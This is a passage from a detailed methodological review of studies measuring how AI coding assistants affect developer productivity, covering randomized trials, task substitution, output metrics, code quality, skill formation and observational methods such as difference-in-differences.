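Cui and colleagues estimate that, in the weeks before the control groups at Microsoft and Accenture got access, the offer raised the number of pull requests by 4.7% (standard error 3.6 points) and use raised it by 20.2% (standard error 14.4 points). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Dividing to get the effect of use doesn't make the result any clearer, because it scales up the uncertainty along with the effect.

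The offer effect is smaller than the use effect because take-up was slow. At Microsoft, the offer effect was 3.9% and the use effect 22.2%, which implies that the offer raised the share of users by only about 18 points on average. Only 8.5% of the developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the control group also got access soon afterwards. At Accenture, which provided training and asked managers to encourage use, the same calculation gives about 50 points.

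Low take-up makes a trial much less informative. If the offer gets only 18 more developers in 100 to use the assistant, the measurable effect shrinks to 18% of its full size, and the trial needs about 30 times as many developers (1 ÷ 0.18²) to detect it. The outcome was also noisy, since developers at Accenture completed no pull requests in 87% of their recorded weeks.

This is why Cui and colleagues' best-known figure, 26% more pull requests with a standard error of 10.3 points, comes from a different calculation, which estimates the effect of use over a longer period and gives more weight to weeks in which take-up differed most between the groups. The weighting is sensible because a week in which both groups use Copilot equally provides no information about its effect. Without the weights, however, the estimate is 19% with a standard error of 15 points, which is compatible with no effect.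 Microsoft's experiment supplies nearly two thirds of the combined figure.

The version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* published in *Management Science* reports the same 26% figure, and its abstract adds a warning that results vary across the experiments.

The effect of use applies to developers who took up the tool because they were offered it, and they may not be typical. Cui and colleagues suggest that junior developers who still read every email may be the most likely both to respond and to benefit. Those who respond could instead benefit less, if people who write little code have more time for such emails. At Microsoft, 82% of developers with shorter tenure had tried Copilot by the end of the data, compared with 72% of those with longer tenure. The shorter-tenure group also seemed to gain more, with a 39% increase in pull requests compared with 13%, though chance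 could explain that difference.

The division also assumes that the offer changes output only through use of the tool. At Accenture, managers' extra attention might have raised output by itself, and that gain would be counted as an effect of Copilot. Cui and colleagues also count people as users from the first time they try the tool, even if they stop using it a week later. The 26% is therefore an estimate of the effect of starting to use Copilot, and the effect of steady use may be larger.

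A manager deciding whether to buy licenses would once have cared most about the effect of offering the tool, because many employees would have ignored it. Cui and colleagues argue that the effect of using the tool is now more relevant because adoption has grown. They are right about adoption, but results for autocomplete tools from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to the effects of what a company would buy today.

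Newer trials have the same problem with take-up. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on the company's trial with social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Beginning in March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Of those given access, 42% used AI for data analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% of the control group. The group with access started 14% more empirical projects over six months but didn't submit or post more papers. These are the effects of offering the tools to researchers who hadn't yet adopted them, many of whom changed their habits only a little.

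### When people leave halfway

An Accenture experiment that Cui and colleagues exclude from their main results shows that losing many participants doesn't always bias a comparison. Accenture began the experiment in April 2023 and laid off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. The layoffs affected both groups about equally, so the 204 remaining developers still made a fair comparison. Accenture abandoned the experiment anyway, and there is no record of which developers in the control group used Copilot before October.

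If nobody did, the estimated effect of use is 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, which is very weak evidence of harm. Including this result lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%, which the main table does not show.

METR's unfinished tasks involved far fewer people than these layoffs, but they damage the comparison more because developers left them undone in response to the random assignment. Employers' decisions to lay off staff didn't depend on the assignment.

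### Knowing the assignment, learning and order

Developers always know whether they may use AI, so these studies can't be blinded as many drug trials are. Developers who enjoy the tool may concentrate harder when allowed to use it, and those who resent having to code by hand may work more slowly without it. Several of METR's late-2025 participants plainly disliked working without AI. Such resentment would make AI look more helpful than it is, while the tasks developers withheld from the study make it look less helpful. METR's raw estimates of the speedup are therefore probably too low, though the true speedup could still be smaller than they suggest.

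The results may also depend on how much practice developers had with the assistant. At the electronics manufacturer, some teams got access only six weeks before others, so the experiment there mostly measured people's first weeks with Copilot. Cui and colleagues compared the first three months after adoption with later months and found 32% more pull requests in both periods. The standard errors were 18 and 22 points, so the study could have missed a large change in either direction. Copilot probably improved over the same months, which would look like developers learning to use it.

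Order matters when the same person works under more than one condition. Suppose everybody scores ten points higher in the afternoon because they have got to know the code. If all participants work without AI in the morning and with it after lunch, the ten points will look like an effect of AI. Giving half of them the opposite order cancels this out, as long as the morning's condition doesn't change how much people learn. But a developer who let an agent do the morning's work may know the code less well in the afternoon. The safest check is to analyze only each person's first condition, which discards half the data.

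### A one-day trial and other repairs

The first possible fix METR lists is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. More people would presumably agree to give up AI for a day than for months. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, the trial at an Indian IT services firm, tried this in August 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees: 849 to no AI, 2,977 to a weaker assistant and 2,980 to a stronger one. They expected about 5,000 to turn up.

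Several details of the design deal with the problems that hurt METR's study:

- The firm removed employees' existing AI tools without announcing it in advance, and participants learned their own condition only when they first logged in. Nobody could stay at home because of a bad draw.
- The researchers chose the tasks, so participants couldn't withhold any.
- The outcome is a score for work done in a fixed time, and a task with no submission scores zero. A developer who gives up without AI pulls down the group's average instead of vanishing from it.
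- Everyone kept the same AI access all day, so the two halves of the day don't mix conditions with and without AI. What did change at lunch was the form of the instructions, from written specifications to interview transcripts or the reverse, in an order that chance decided.

The researchers also did not tell participants the hypotheses or that other groups existed. This may have limited resentment, although colleagues at the same site could have compared their experiences during a 90-minute lunch break.

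The design also has selection effects. Before the trial, the researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt when given the pasted specification. This excluded trivial tasks, but it also removed the kind of work on which AI saves the most time, much as METR's developers did by withholding tasks. A gain measured on the remaining 14 tasks would probably understate the gain on ordinary work.

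The handling of people without coding skills pushes the estimated gain in the other direction. The trial includes 2,556 employees from sales, marketing and similar jobs, all with AI. The researchers set their score without AI to zero, so every point they earn counts as a gain from AI. Zero is a reasonable guess for most of them, but the results for developers are a better starting point because developers have a real control group.

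No-shows could also distort the main estimate. The analysis includes everyone who received an assignment, and if absent employees count as zeros, the measured gain in points would shrink by about a quarter, though the ratio between the groups' scores would stay the same. The trial's registry entry, last updated on August 10, 2026, lists no results.

A single day can't show how people's work changes over months, or what happens to a team when everyone has the tool. Taking away tools that people use daily measures how well they cope without AI on short notice. Developers who had worked without it for a month might do better.

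Another repair is to let everyone keep some AI, since people have less reason to refuse if the worst outcome is working with an older model. METR's list of its research up to August 2026 contains no new trial with a no-AI group, and participants in its November pilot worked with either a newer or an older model. Researchers could in principle multiply the results of such comparisons to estimate the effect against no AI. If the older model had a time ratio of 0.7 against no AI (an invented figure), the pilot's ratio of 0.55 between the two models would put the newer one at 0.55 × 0.7, or about 0.39. But each comparison adds its own error, and the first one still needs people working without AI.

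A trial could also forbid AI on a smaller share of tasks. METR's developers objected to doing half of their work without AI, and a trial could instead randomly forbid it on one task in ten. The precision of a comparison depends on the product of the two shares, which falls from 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9, so the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, or about 2,200 instead of METR's 800. It is hard to predict whether a developer would then list a job that takes 20 hours by hand, since a one-in-ten risk of losing more than two working days is still unpleasant.

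Developers could write down each task they withhold, with the same two forecasts they give for the others, with very little effort. Researchers would then know how much work is missing and how much time the developers expected AI to save on it. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the time savings on average, but their forecasts helped identify the issues where AI was more useful. Forecasts for the withheld tasks would therefore at least narrow the choice among the nine guesses in the table above.

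## When AI changes the work being measured

One participant in METR's late-2025 study withheld tasks from the study that would take 20 hours by hand and only two with AI. AI saves 18 hours on such a task only if the developer would otherwise have spent 20 hours on it. Without AI, they might have built a smaller version or never started.

Comparing the time developers take with and without AI measures the speedup accurately only if the work is the same in both cases. But AI changes which tasks developers take on, how large each task grows and how good the result is. Any of these changes can make the gain look larger or smaller than it is, even if researchers time the work accurately.

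### A 40-hour week

Suppose that, before AI, a developer spent 30 hours a week on work that AI can't help with, such as talking to customers, and 10 hours coding. AI then makes coding five times faster, and the developer starts spending 20 hours a week on each.

| | Old week, by hand | Old week's work, with AI | New week, with AI | New week's work, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can't help with | 30 h | 30 h | 20 h | 20 h |
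| Coding | 10 h | 2 h | 20 h | 100 h |
| Total | 40 h | 32 h | 40 h | 120 h |

The old week's work now takes 32 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.25 times. The new week's work would have taken 120 hours by hand, an apparent speedup of 3 times. Both calculations are correct, but they are based on different lists of tasks. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) argues that the increase in the value of the week's work lies between the two.

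The gain is at least 1.25 because, with AI, the developer could have kept the old mix and done 1.25 times as much of everything in 40 hours. The developer chose a different week, so that week was presumably worth at least as much.

The gain is at most 3 because the old mix of work was worth at least a third of the new week's output. Before AI, the developer could have produced a third of that output by hand in 40 hours, but preferred the old mix.

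The exact figure depends on how well extra code makes up for less time with customers. Economists often use a formula in which two kinds of work can partly replace each other. Fitting this formula to the developer's move from 10 hours of coding to 20 gives a gain of about 1.8 times.

AI can change how much of each kind of work a developer completes, even if the hours spent on each stay the same. In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, both before and after AI. AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The engineer is 67% faster on the mix of tasks done before AI and 200% faster on the mix done after, and produces 124% more value under the formula METR assumes.

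Economists have used this argument for about a century to measure the cost of living. If beef becomes expensive, people buy more chicken. The increase in the price of last year's shopping list then overstates how much worse off they are, and the increase in the price of this year's list understates it. METR's version uses hours instead of prices.

In general, suppose the work AI can help with took a share s of the old week and takes a share s′ of the new one, and AI does it k times faster. The lower bound is then 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k), and the upper bound is 1 − s′ + s′k. The lower bound can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 1.33 for this developer, but the upper bound grows with k without limit. If AI coded 50 times faster and the developer still split the week evenly, the bounds would be 1.32 and 25.5. The time a week's output would have taken by hand therefore becomes a less informative measure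 of the real gain as the tools improve.

Both bounds assume that developers put their time where it is worth most and know how much AI speeds up each task. METR's early-2025 participants did not know this. If this developer wrongly believed that AI made coding faster, they would have given up ten hours with customers for nothing, and the new week would be worth less than the old one. People also spend time learning a new tool before it helps them, and employers sometimes reward the wrong work. METR acknowledges that such problems could reverse the order of the bounds. The argument also assumes that doubling all the work doubles its value.

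A trial that times tasks chosen before AI existed would estimate the gain on old tasks, while asking people how long this month's work would have taken by hand estimates the gain on new ones. METR's trials fall somewhere in between. The developers listed their tasks knowing they might or might not be allowed to use AI, so METR finds the results hard to interpret.

### Work that is worth doing only with AI

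METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it much faster. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe how one of them began building apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

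Suppose a researcher could build a dashboard in 40 hours by hand or in one hour with AI, and the dashboard is worth three hours of the researcher's time. If asked how long it would have taken without AI, the researcher can truthfully say 40 hours, which implies a saving of 39 hours. The real gain is two hours, the three hours the dashboard is worth minus the one spent building it. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report being several times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

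Researchers can ask about value directly in a survey. In early 2026, METR asked technical workers how long it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as their previous month's. For the developer with the 40-hour week, a correct answer would give the 1.8 figure. The median gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier came from this question and two others about value.

Answers about value can also be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It believed that a third person's agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but suspected that the person's output had increased more than its value.

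Calculating the gain from last year's timesheet is safer, but only if the tasks within each category stay the same. A developer may spend five hours a week on tests in both years, yet write different tests once AI can produce some of them in seconds. METR makes this criticism of Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory estimated the time saved on requests people sent to Claude, then applied it to whole categories of work as they were before AI. If people mostly bring Claude the tasks it does well, the saving across the whole category could be much smaller.

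### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has estimated how much work goes into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI used 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. The method works like this:

1. Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request's description, its commit messages and a sample of the changed code.
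2. Each model estimates how many hours an experienced engineer who knows the code would need to produce exactly that change without AI. Epoch AI takes the middle estimate.
3. Epoch AI divides those hours evenly among the days on which people committed work to the pull request.
4. Adding up the hours gives a daily total for each person.

Here are the results for the 41 core contributors:

| Quarter | Days with contributions | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
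|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% at the start represents only two days out of 101, so the rest of 2025 is a better baseline. Compared with that baseline, the share of days worth 24 hours or more rose at least eightfold.

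The models are estimating the equivalent of the 120 hours in the 40-hour example, so the 8.2% doesn't prove a huge speed-up, even though nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day. Epoch AI warns that the figures are only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

Even as an upper bound, the figures depend on the models' estimates being about right. The three models' rankings of pull requests by size agree closely, but for the median pull request the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice as high as it should be, a day's output estimated at 24 hours of work represents only 12. METR, whose transcript analysis inspired the method, compared its model's estimates with human ones, but that model had access to whole transcripts. Epoch AI doesn't assume that METR's check applies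 to its own estimates.

Commit dates can also be misleading. An engineer who works on a change for four days and commits it all on the fifth gets credit for several days' work on one day, even without AI. Longer code could raise the estimates too. Epoch AI told the models that line counts are a weak signal of difficulty, but it still asked them to estimate the time for the exact change, including any code a person would not have written.

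Errors that stay the same from quarter to quarter can't explain the rise, so the trend is more believable than any single percentage. These engineers are very probably producing much more code per day than in 2025. How much of that increase is time saved depends on how much of the code they would have written anyway.

### Counting lines, commits and pull requests

Many companies count output instead of making such estimates. In the 40-hour example, the developer's weekly code output grows from what would take 10 hours to write by hand to what would take 100. If pull requests stayed the same size, the developer would open ten times as many, even though the week's work is worth at most three times as much.

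AI can also raise the counts by writing longer code for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour on the issues where they could use AI. The forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the issue would take without AI, which serves as a measure of its size. The difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and files that other programs generate add noise to line counts.

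The same issues took 19% longer with AI allowed, but developers wrote 47% more lines of code. Lines per hour therefore rose by about 24% (1.47 / 1.19), so a company tracking that measure would have recorded a gain from a tool that slowed its developers down.

A few people can also dominate an average line count. In the first part of Borg and colleagues' experiment, developers with AI added an average of 643 lines to complete the feature, and those without it added 216. One submission with AI had 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. Four submissions with AI had more than 2,000 lines each, and the other 35 averaged about 186, fewer than the 216 without AI. The median was also lower with AI, at 123 lines against 166, according to the paper's table, though a sentence in its text reverses the order.

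The estimated effect of an AI coding assistant can depend on whether output is measured in commits or lines of code. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) estimated that adopting Cursor raised the number of lines added per month to open-source projects by 28.6%, but raised the number of commits by 2.6%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Developers can also raise their pull request count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, and may do so more often once an agent can do the splitting. An agent could also lower the count by putting work that a person would have split up into one large pull request.

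Time per pull request has the same weakness. If pull requests become half as large, the average time for each roughly halves, even if developers work at the same speed. Before comparing either number across years, a company should check whether its pull requests still contain about the same amount of work.

### When a task grows along the way

Defining tasks in advance, as METR did in early 2025, prevents developers from splitting them up later, but a task can still grow. "Add a setting for the date format" can mean one option with no documentation, or five options with tests and a help page. This growth is often called scope creep. If it happens more on tasks where developers may use AI, those tasks take longer, and the study underestimates how much AI speeds up the same work.

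Some of METR's early-2025 participants said that using AI changed how much work they did. One said they would probably have put less effort into the project's Python tooling without AI, and another made tedious improvements that they might otherwise have skipped. Others said it didn't, including one who knew the code so well that the scope of the work was "not variable".

The 47% increase in lines could reflect larger tasks or wordier code. If the extra lines were all useful work, developers with AI did 47% more work in 19% more time, which is a speed-up. As a rough guide, the slowdown disappears if about two fifths of the extra code was useful (19 ÷ 47), assuming that useful work grows in proportion to code. Either explanation fits the line counts, and the 47% is itself uncertain.

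After the trial, METR also asked the developers whether their tasks had grown when they used AI. Those who said yes had been slowed down less than those who said no. This is only weak evidence against scope creep as the cause of the slowdown, because there were just 16 developers and they were judging their own work from memory. Developers for whom AI worked well may also have expanded their tasks because they had time to spare.

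METR listed scope creep among the explanations with an unclear effect, which seems right. It may have exaggerated the slowdown, but there is no good evidence that it explains the whole slowdown.

Fixing the scope with tests, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids the problem but ignores anything useful that developers add. Reviewers who don't know whether the developer had AI could instead compare each finished change with its original description and record any additions or omissions. A trial could then report both the time taken and the amount of work delivered.

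### Quality and the next developer

A developer might save 20 minutes on a change by leaving code that is harder to follow. If each later change to that code takes two minutes longer, the saving is gone after ten changes. Timing that stops at the merge includes the 20 minutes saved but misses the later delays.

The experiment by Borg and colleagues is one of the few designed to look for this kind of downside. About half of its participants built a feature, some with AI and some without, and the others extended the results without AI. Its best-known result, a 30.7% lower median time with AI in the first part, doesn't come from a randomized comparison. The researchers gave AI to people who already used it habitually and preferred working with it, partly so that nobody would be tempted to break the rules. The AI group also had more Java beginners. The 30.7% is therefore an association, though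 it is plausible as an estimate of AI's effect.

The second group received randomly assigned code to extend. Developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who extended code written without AI took 173. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56), with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either.

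The interval is too wide for "no significant difference" to be very reassuring. A penalty of 38 minutes on a 173-minute job is 22%. If every later change of similar size took 22% longer, the second one would cancel the first developer's saving of 30.7%. But the data are at least as consistent with a benefit to later developers. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second part, and with 75 they could reliably detect only large effects.

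Timing was also a problem because almost half of the participants in the whole experiment took breaks. The researchers asked people to estimate their own times in half-hour steps and used many of these estimates instead of the recorded times. They counted only solutions that passed the tests. The second group also worked without AI. A developer today would probably extend the program with an agent, and code that confuses a person might not confuse an agent, or vice versa.

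### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

One follow-up task can't show effects that accumulate over months. To study these, He et al. tracked 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, along with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. They dated adoption from when someone first added a Cursor configuration file. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

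Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month after adoption, and commits rose by 55%. After two months, neither increase was still significant.

There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from an automatic code checker and 42% in a complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to understand. Both measures are project totals, so they rise as a project grows. After adjusting for size and for how fast the code was growing, He and colleagues found no clear effect of Cursor on the number of warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. So Cursor mainly produced more code, with roughly the usual number of warnings per line, and the code was somewhat harder to understand.

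This fits with Borg and colleagues' result better than it first appears to. Their quality score averages over all the files in a program, so a program that is longer but no worse written doesn't lose points, even though a developer maintaining it has more to read.

He and colleagues also estimated whether the more complex code slowed the projects down later. By their coefficients, 42% more complexity would cut the lines added in the following month by about 22%. In the same model, Cursor nearly triples the lines added, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that gain. The researchers think that is unlikely, and suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Output remained higher in months when someone was still editing the configuration file, which supports this explanation, although those could also just be busy months.

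The results are hard to apply to a company in late 2026. The tools date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Volunteers can stop using a tool whenever they like, and they may review code less strictly than a company would. The researchers also measured speed partly by lines added, so verbose code may explain some of the initial surge, and some of the later fall may not have been a real loss of output.

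### Learning less on the way

Developers may also learn less when they use AI. Someone who struggles through a task by hand usually understands the code better afterwards, and will need that understanding to check an agent's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI reduces that understanding.

According to Anthropic's published account of the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers. They used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that juggle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Randomly chosen participants got a chat assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

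The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI (p = 0.01). Anthropic's account describes this as "17% lower", which means 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to review AI-written code.

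How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four participants who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes, against about 25 for those without AI, and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. In a trial that recorded only time, full delegation would look best. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who delegated everything may already have been less interested in learning.

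Other trials found effects in opposite directions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI scored higher on a later test, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. Cheating may explain some of the first result, because the AI group was also more likely to break the rules during that test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but made them worse at working without it afterwards. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

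The effect on learning therefore probably depends on whether people ask AI to explain the work or to do it. The effect may also fade, but Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, so it can't show how much the participants would have known a month later. To measure this effect, a company could time developers as they fix a bug, without AI, in code they changed some weeks earlier.

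## Comparisons without random assignment

The companies in Cui and colleagues' experiments could withhold Copilot from some developers because they hadn't yet decided whether to buy it. Few companies would now take a coding assistant away from half their staff, so most current evidence comes from records that companies and GitHub already keep of who used which tool and what they merged. Observational studies using these records cover far more people than any trial, with Demirer and colleagues using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so whatever led developers to adopt AI may also have changed their output.

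### Before and after

The simplest method compares a company's output before and after it adopted AI, but hiring alone can raise output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were also more developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier rate.

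Averages per developer can also mislead, because they rise when a company lays off people who merge little and fall when it hires beginners. The safest check is to follow the same people over time. At this company, the 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output 2.15-fold, so staff turnover doesn't explain the rise.

The effects of deadlines and newer models are harder to remove. If a team starts using an assistant in the lull after a release and the team's output is measured in the rush before the next one, the assistant will seem to help even if it does nothing. A company that bought an assistant in mid-2025 was using much better models by early 2026, so the change in its output between those dates combines the effect of buying the tool with the effect of upgrading it.

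Noda's *AI and engineering velocity* reports a much larger before-and-after comparison, covering more than 400 companies. Between November 2024 and February 2026, use of AI tools rose by an average of 65%, while median pull request throughput rose by 7.76%. The data and the proprietary throughput measure both come from DX, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Noda, who runs DX, concludes that most organizations gain 5–15% from current tools.

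That conclusion doesn't follow from the data. There is no comparison group, so the 7.76% includes the effects of everything else that happened at these companies over the 15 months. The companies were also already using AI at the start, so the figure at best measures the effect of using more of it.

The implied gain per user depends heavily on the starting level of use. Suppose "use" means the share of developers with an assistant, and nothing else changed. If the share rose by 65%, from 40% to 66%, a 7.76% rise in average output would mean that each user merged about 34% more than a non-user. If it rose from 20% to 33%, each user would have merged about 68% more. Both starting levels are hypothetical, but they show that a small rise in a company's average can correspond to a large gain per user. Readers of DX's newsletter raised a related objection, that "AI usage" could mean anything from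 autocomplete to generating whole features.

The median company may also not represent most companies well. DX's *AI productivity gains*, an interview about the results, gives a median gain of about 8% and a mean of about 11%, so some companies must have gained much more than the median. It also puts most organizations in the 10–15% range, which is impossible if the median is 8%.

### Adopters and everyone else

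Another option is to compare people who use AI with people who don't over the same months. Both groups go through the same holidays and the same economy, but they are made up of different people.

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed two years of logs from JetBrains code editors, starting in October 2022. They compared 400 devices whose owners used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 devices whose owners never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. Deletions also grew faster among AI users, by 102 a month compared with 7.6 among non-users.

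The AI users were already more active in the editor, and Sergeyuk and colleagues say the two groups may have differed in motivation, experience or the kind of work they did. Some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or Copilot, which the logs didn't record. The researchers therefore don't claim that the assistant caused the difference.

The rules for choosing the two groups could by themselves produce part of the difference. An AI user had to open the editor in each of the last seven months, whereas a non-user only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024. Because months without activity counted as zero, a non-user who spent the summer of 2024 on leave or working in another editor lowered that group's trend, while an AI user who did the same would have been excluded. Typed characters are also an odd measure of the benefit of a tool that is supposed to reduce typing.

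Adopters and non-adopters can differ greatly. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters' output was nearly two standard deviations above other developers' before they adopted AI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied how tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers took up agents that run in a terminal window. Engineers who had recently created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying one such agent, Copilot CLI, than those who had created none. Among those who tried it, the more active engineers also had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. A group of long-term users will therefore contain a growing share of people who were already productive.

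Engineers also tend to adopt AI tools when their colleagues do. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI roughly tripled if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks. If that whole group was starting a large project, its output would rise along with its use of AI, whether or not the agent helped.

### Activity bias

Comparing each developer with their own past removes stable differences such as skill, but it doesn't account for why the developer adopted the tool when they did. If the reason was a heavy workload, the study will show a gain even if the tool does nothing, an error known as activity bias.

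A hypothetical developer merges three pull requests in an ordinary week. In week 5, a deadline arrives, and they merge eight a week for two weeks. The extra work also persuades them to install an AI assistant, which does not speed up their work.

| Period | Merged pull requests | Average per week | Change from weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, no assistant | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | |
| Weeks 5–8, with assistant | 8, 8, 3, 3 | 5.5 | +83% |
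| Weeks 9–12, with assistant | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0% |

A study that stops after week 8 would report a gain of 83%, while a longer one would report a large gain that quickly faded. The early surge in commits among the open-source projects that adopted Cursor also faded quickly, and some of it may have come from projects that did so at the start of a busy month.

The bias can also go the other way. Some people wait for a quiet week to learn a new tool, and an assistant they install then will seem to slow them down.

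### Are AI-heavy weeks just busy weeks?

Activity bias persists after adoption, because people tend to use an assistant more in weeks when they write more code. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to separate this bias from Copilot's effect using the records of 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. They compared different weeks for the same engineer and adjusted for the hours the engineer spent in code editors and web browsers. They also dropped weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity, which were probably holidays.

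The researchers sorted the weeks by how often the engineer interacted with Copilot. For the same measured coding and browser time, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use than in their own weeks without Copilot, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of heavy use (at least 165 interactions).

Heilman and colleagues then looked for signs that something other than Copilot was responsible:

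- Using AI in Word, Teams and other office programs barely predicted pull requests, so a general enthusiasm for AI that week doesn't explain the result.
- An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from their teammates, which argues against a shared deadline.
- Use in the previous or following week added almost nothing, as one would expect if long busy spells weren't behind the result.
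- The gain was largest for pull requests touching seven or more files (70% in weeks of heavy use), so engineers weren't just splitting up their work.
- Leaving out pull requests that changed only settings or documentation made the gain larger, at 58% in heavy weeks.

A further test counted the reviews that engineers gave their colleagues. If engineers were writing code instead of reviewing it in the weeks they used Copilot, reviews should have fallen. Reviews rose with Copilot use, much as pull requests did, and the researchers take this as evidence against a trade-off between writing and reviewing code. But the rise also looks like activity bias. Copilot probably helped much less with reviewing than with writing code in 2025, so engineers may just have been more productive overall in the weeks they used it heavily. Copilot may also have freed up time for reviewing, but the data can't be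 used to distinguish these explanations.

When the researchers measured use by the number of days an engineer used Copilot, the gain in the heaviest weeks was larger, at 54%. Days of use depend more on how many days someone spent coding, so this estimate is probably more biased. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of terminal agents also counted days of use, without adjusting for hours worked, and found 50% more merged pull requests in weeks with at least five days of use than in weeks with none. The weeks with none may have included weeks of holiday or meetings.

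Adjusting for coding time also means the 40.5% is a gain per hour of coding. Heilman and colleagues expect the full effect on output to be at least as large, but that holds only if engineers don't spend the time they save on other things.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out the effects of weeks with easier work or unusual motivation. Their estimate is probably too high, but the tests suggest that at least some of the gain is probably real.

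### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences combines the two simple comparisons. It measures how much adopters changed and subtracts how much non-adopters changed over the same period. Here are invented figures for monthly pull requests per developer:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Non-adopters | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Difference | 4 | 7 | **+3** |

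Adopters gained three pull requests relative to non-adopters, or 23% more than the 13 they would have merged if they had improved by the same amount as non-adopters. A before-and-after comparison would give a gain of six, because it includes the improvement of three that non-adopters also made. Comparing the two groups afterwards would give seven, because it includes the adopters' earlier lead of four.

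The calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption that adopters would have changed as much as non-adopters if they hadn't adopted the tool. The groups don't have to start at the same level.

However, "as much" can mean the same number of pull requests or the same percentage. In the table, the non-adopters added three pull requests, which increased their total by half. If the adopters would also have grown by half without AI, they would have reached 15, and the gain from AI would be only one pull request, or 7% rather than 23%. Studies of pull requests often use logarithms, which compare percentage growth. That is usually more sensible when one group is much more productive than the other, but it still assumes that both groups would have grown by the same percentage without AI.

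Researchers usually check for parallel trends in the months before adoption. If adopters' output was already growing faster than non-adopters', the gain afterwards may continue that trend. This check can't detect activity bias. The developer with the useless assistant merged exactly three pull requests in each of the four weeks before adopting it, so their record would pass.

### When developers adopt at different times

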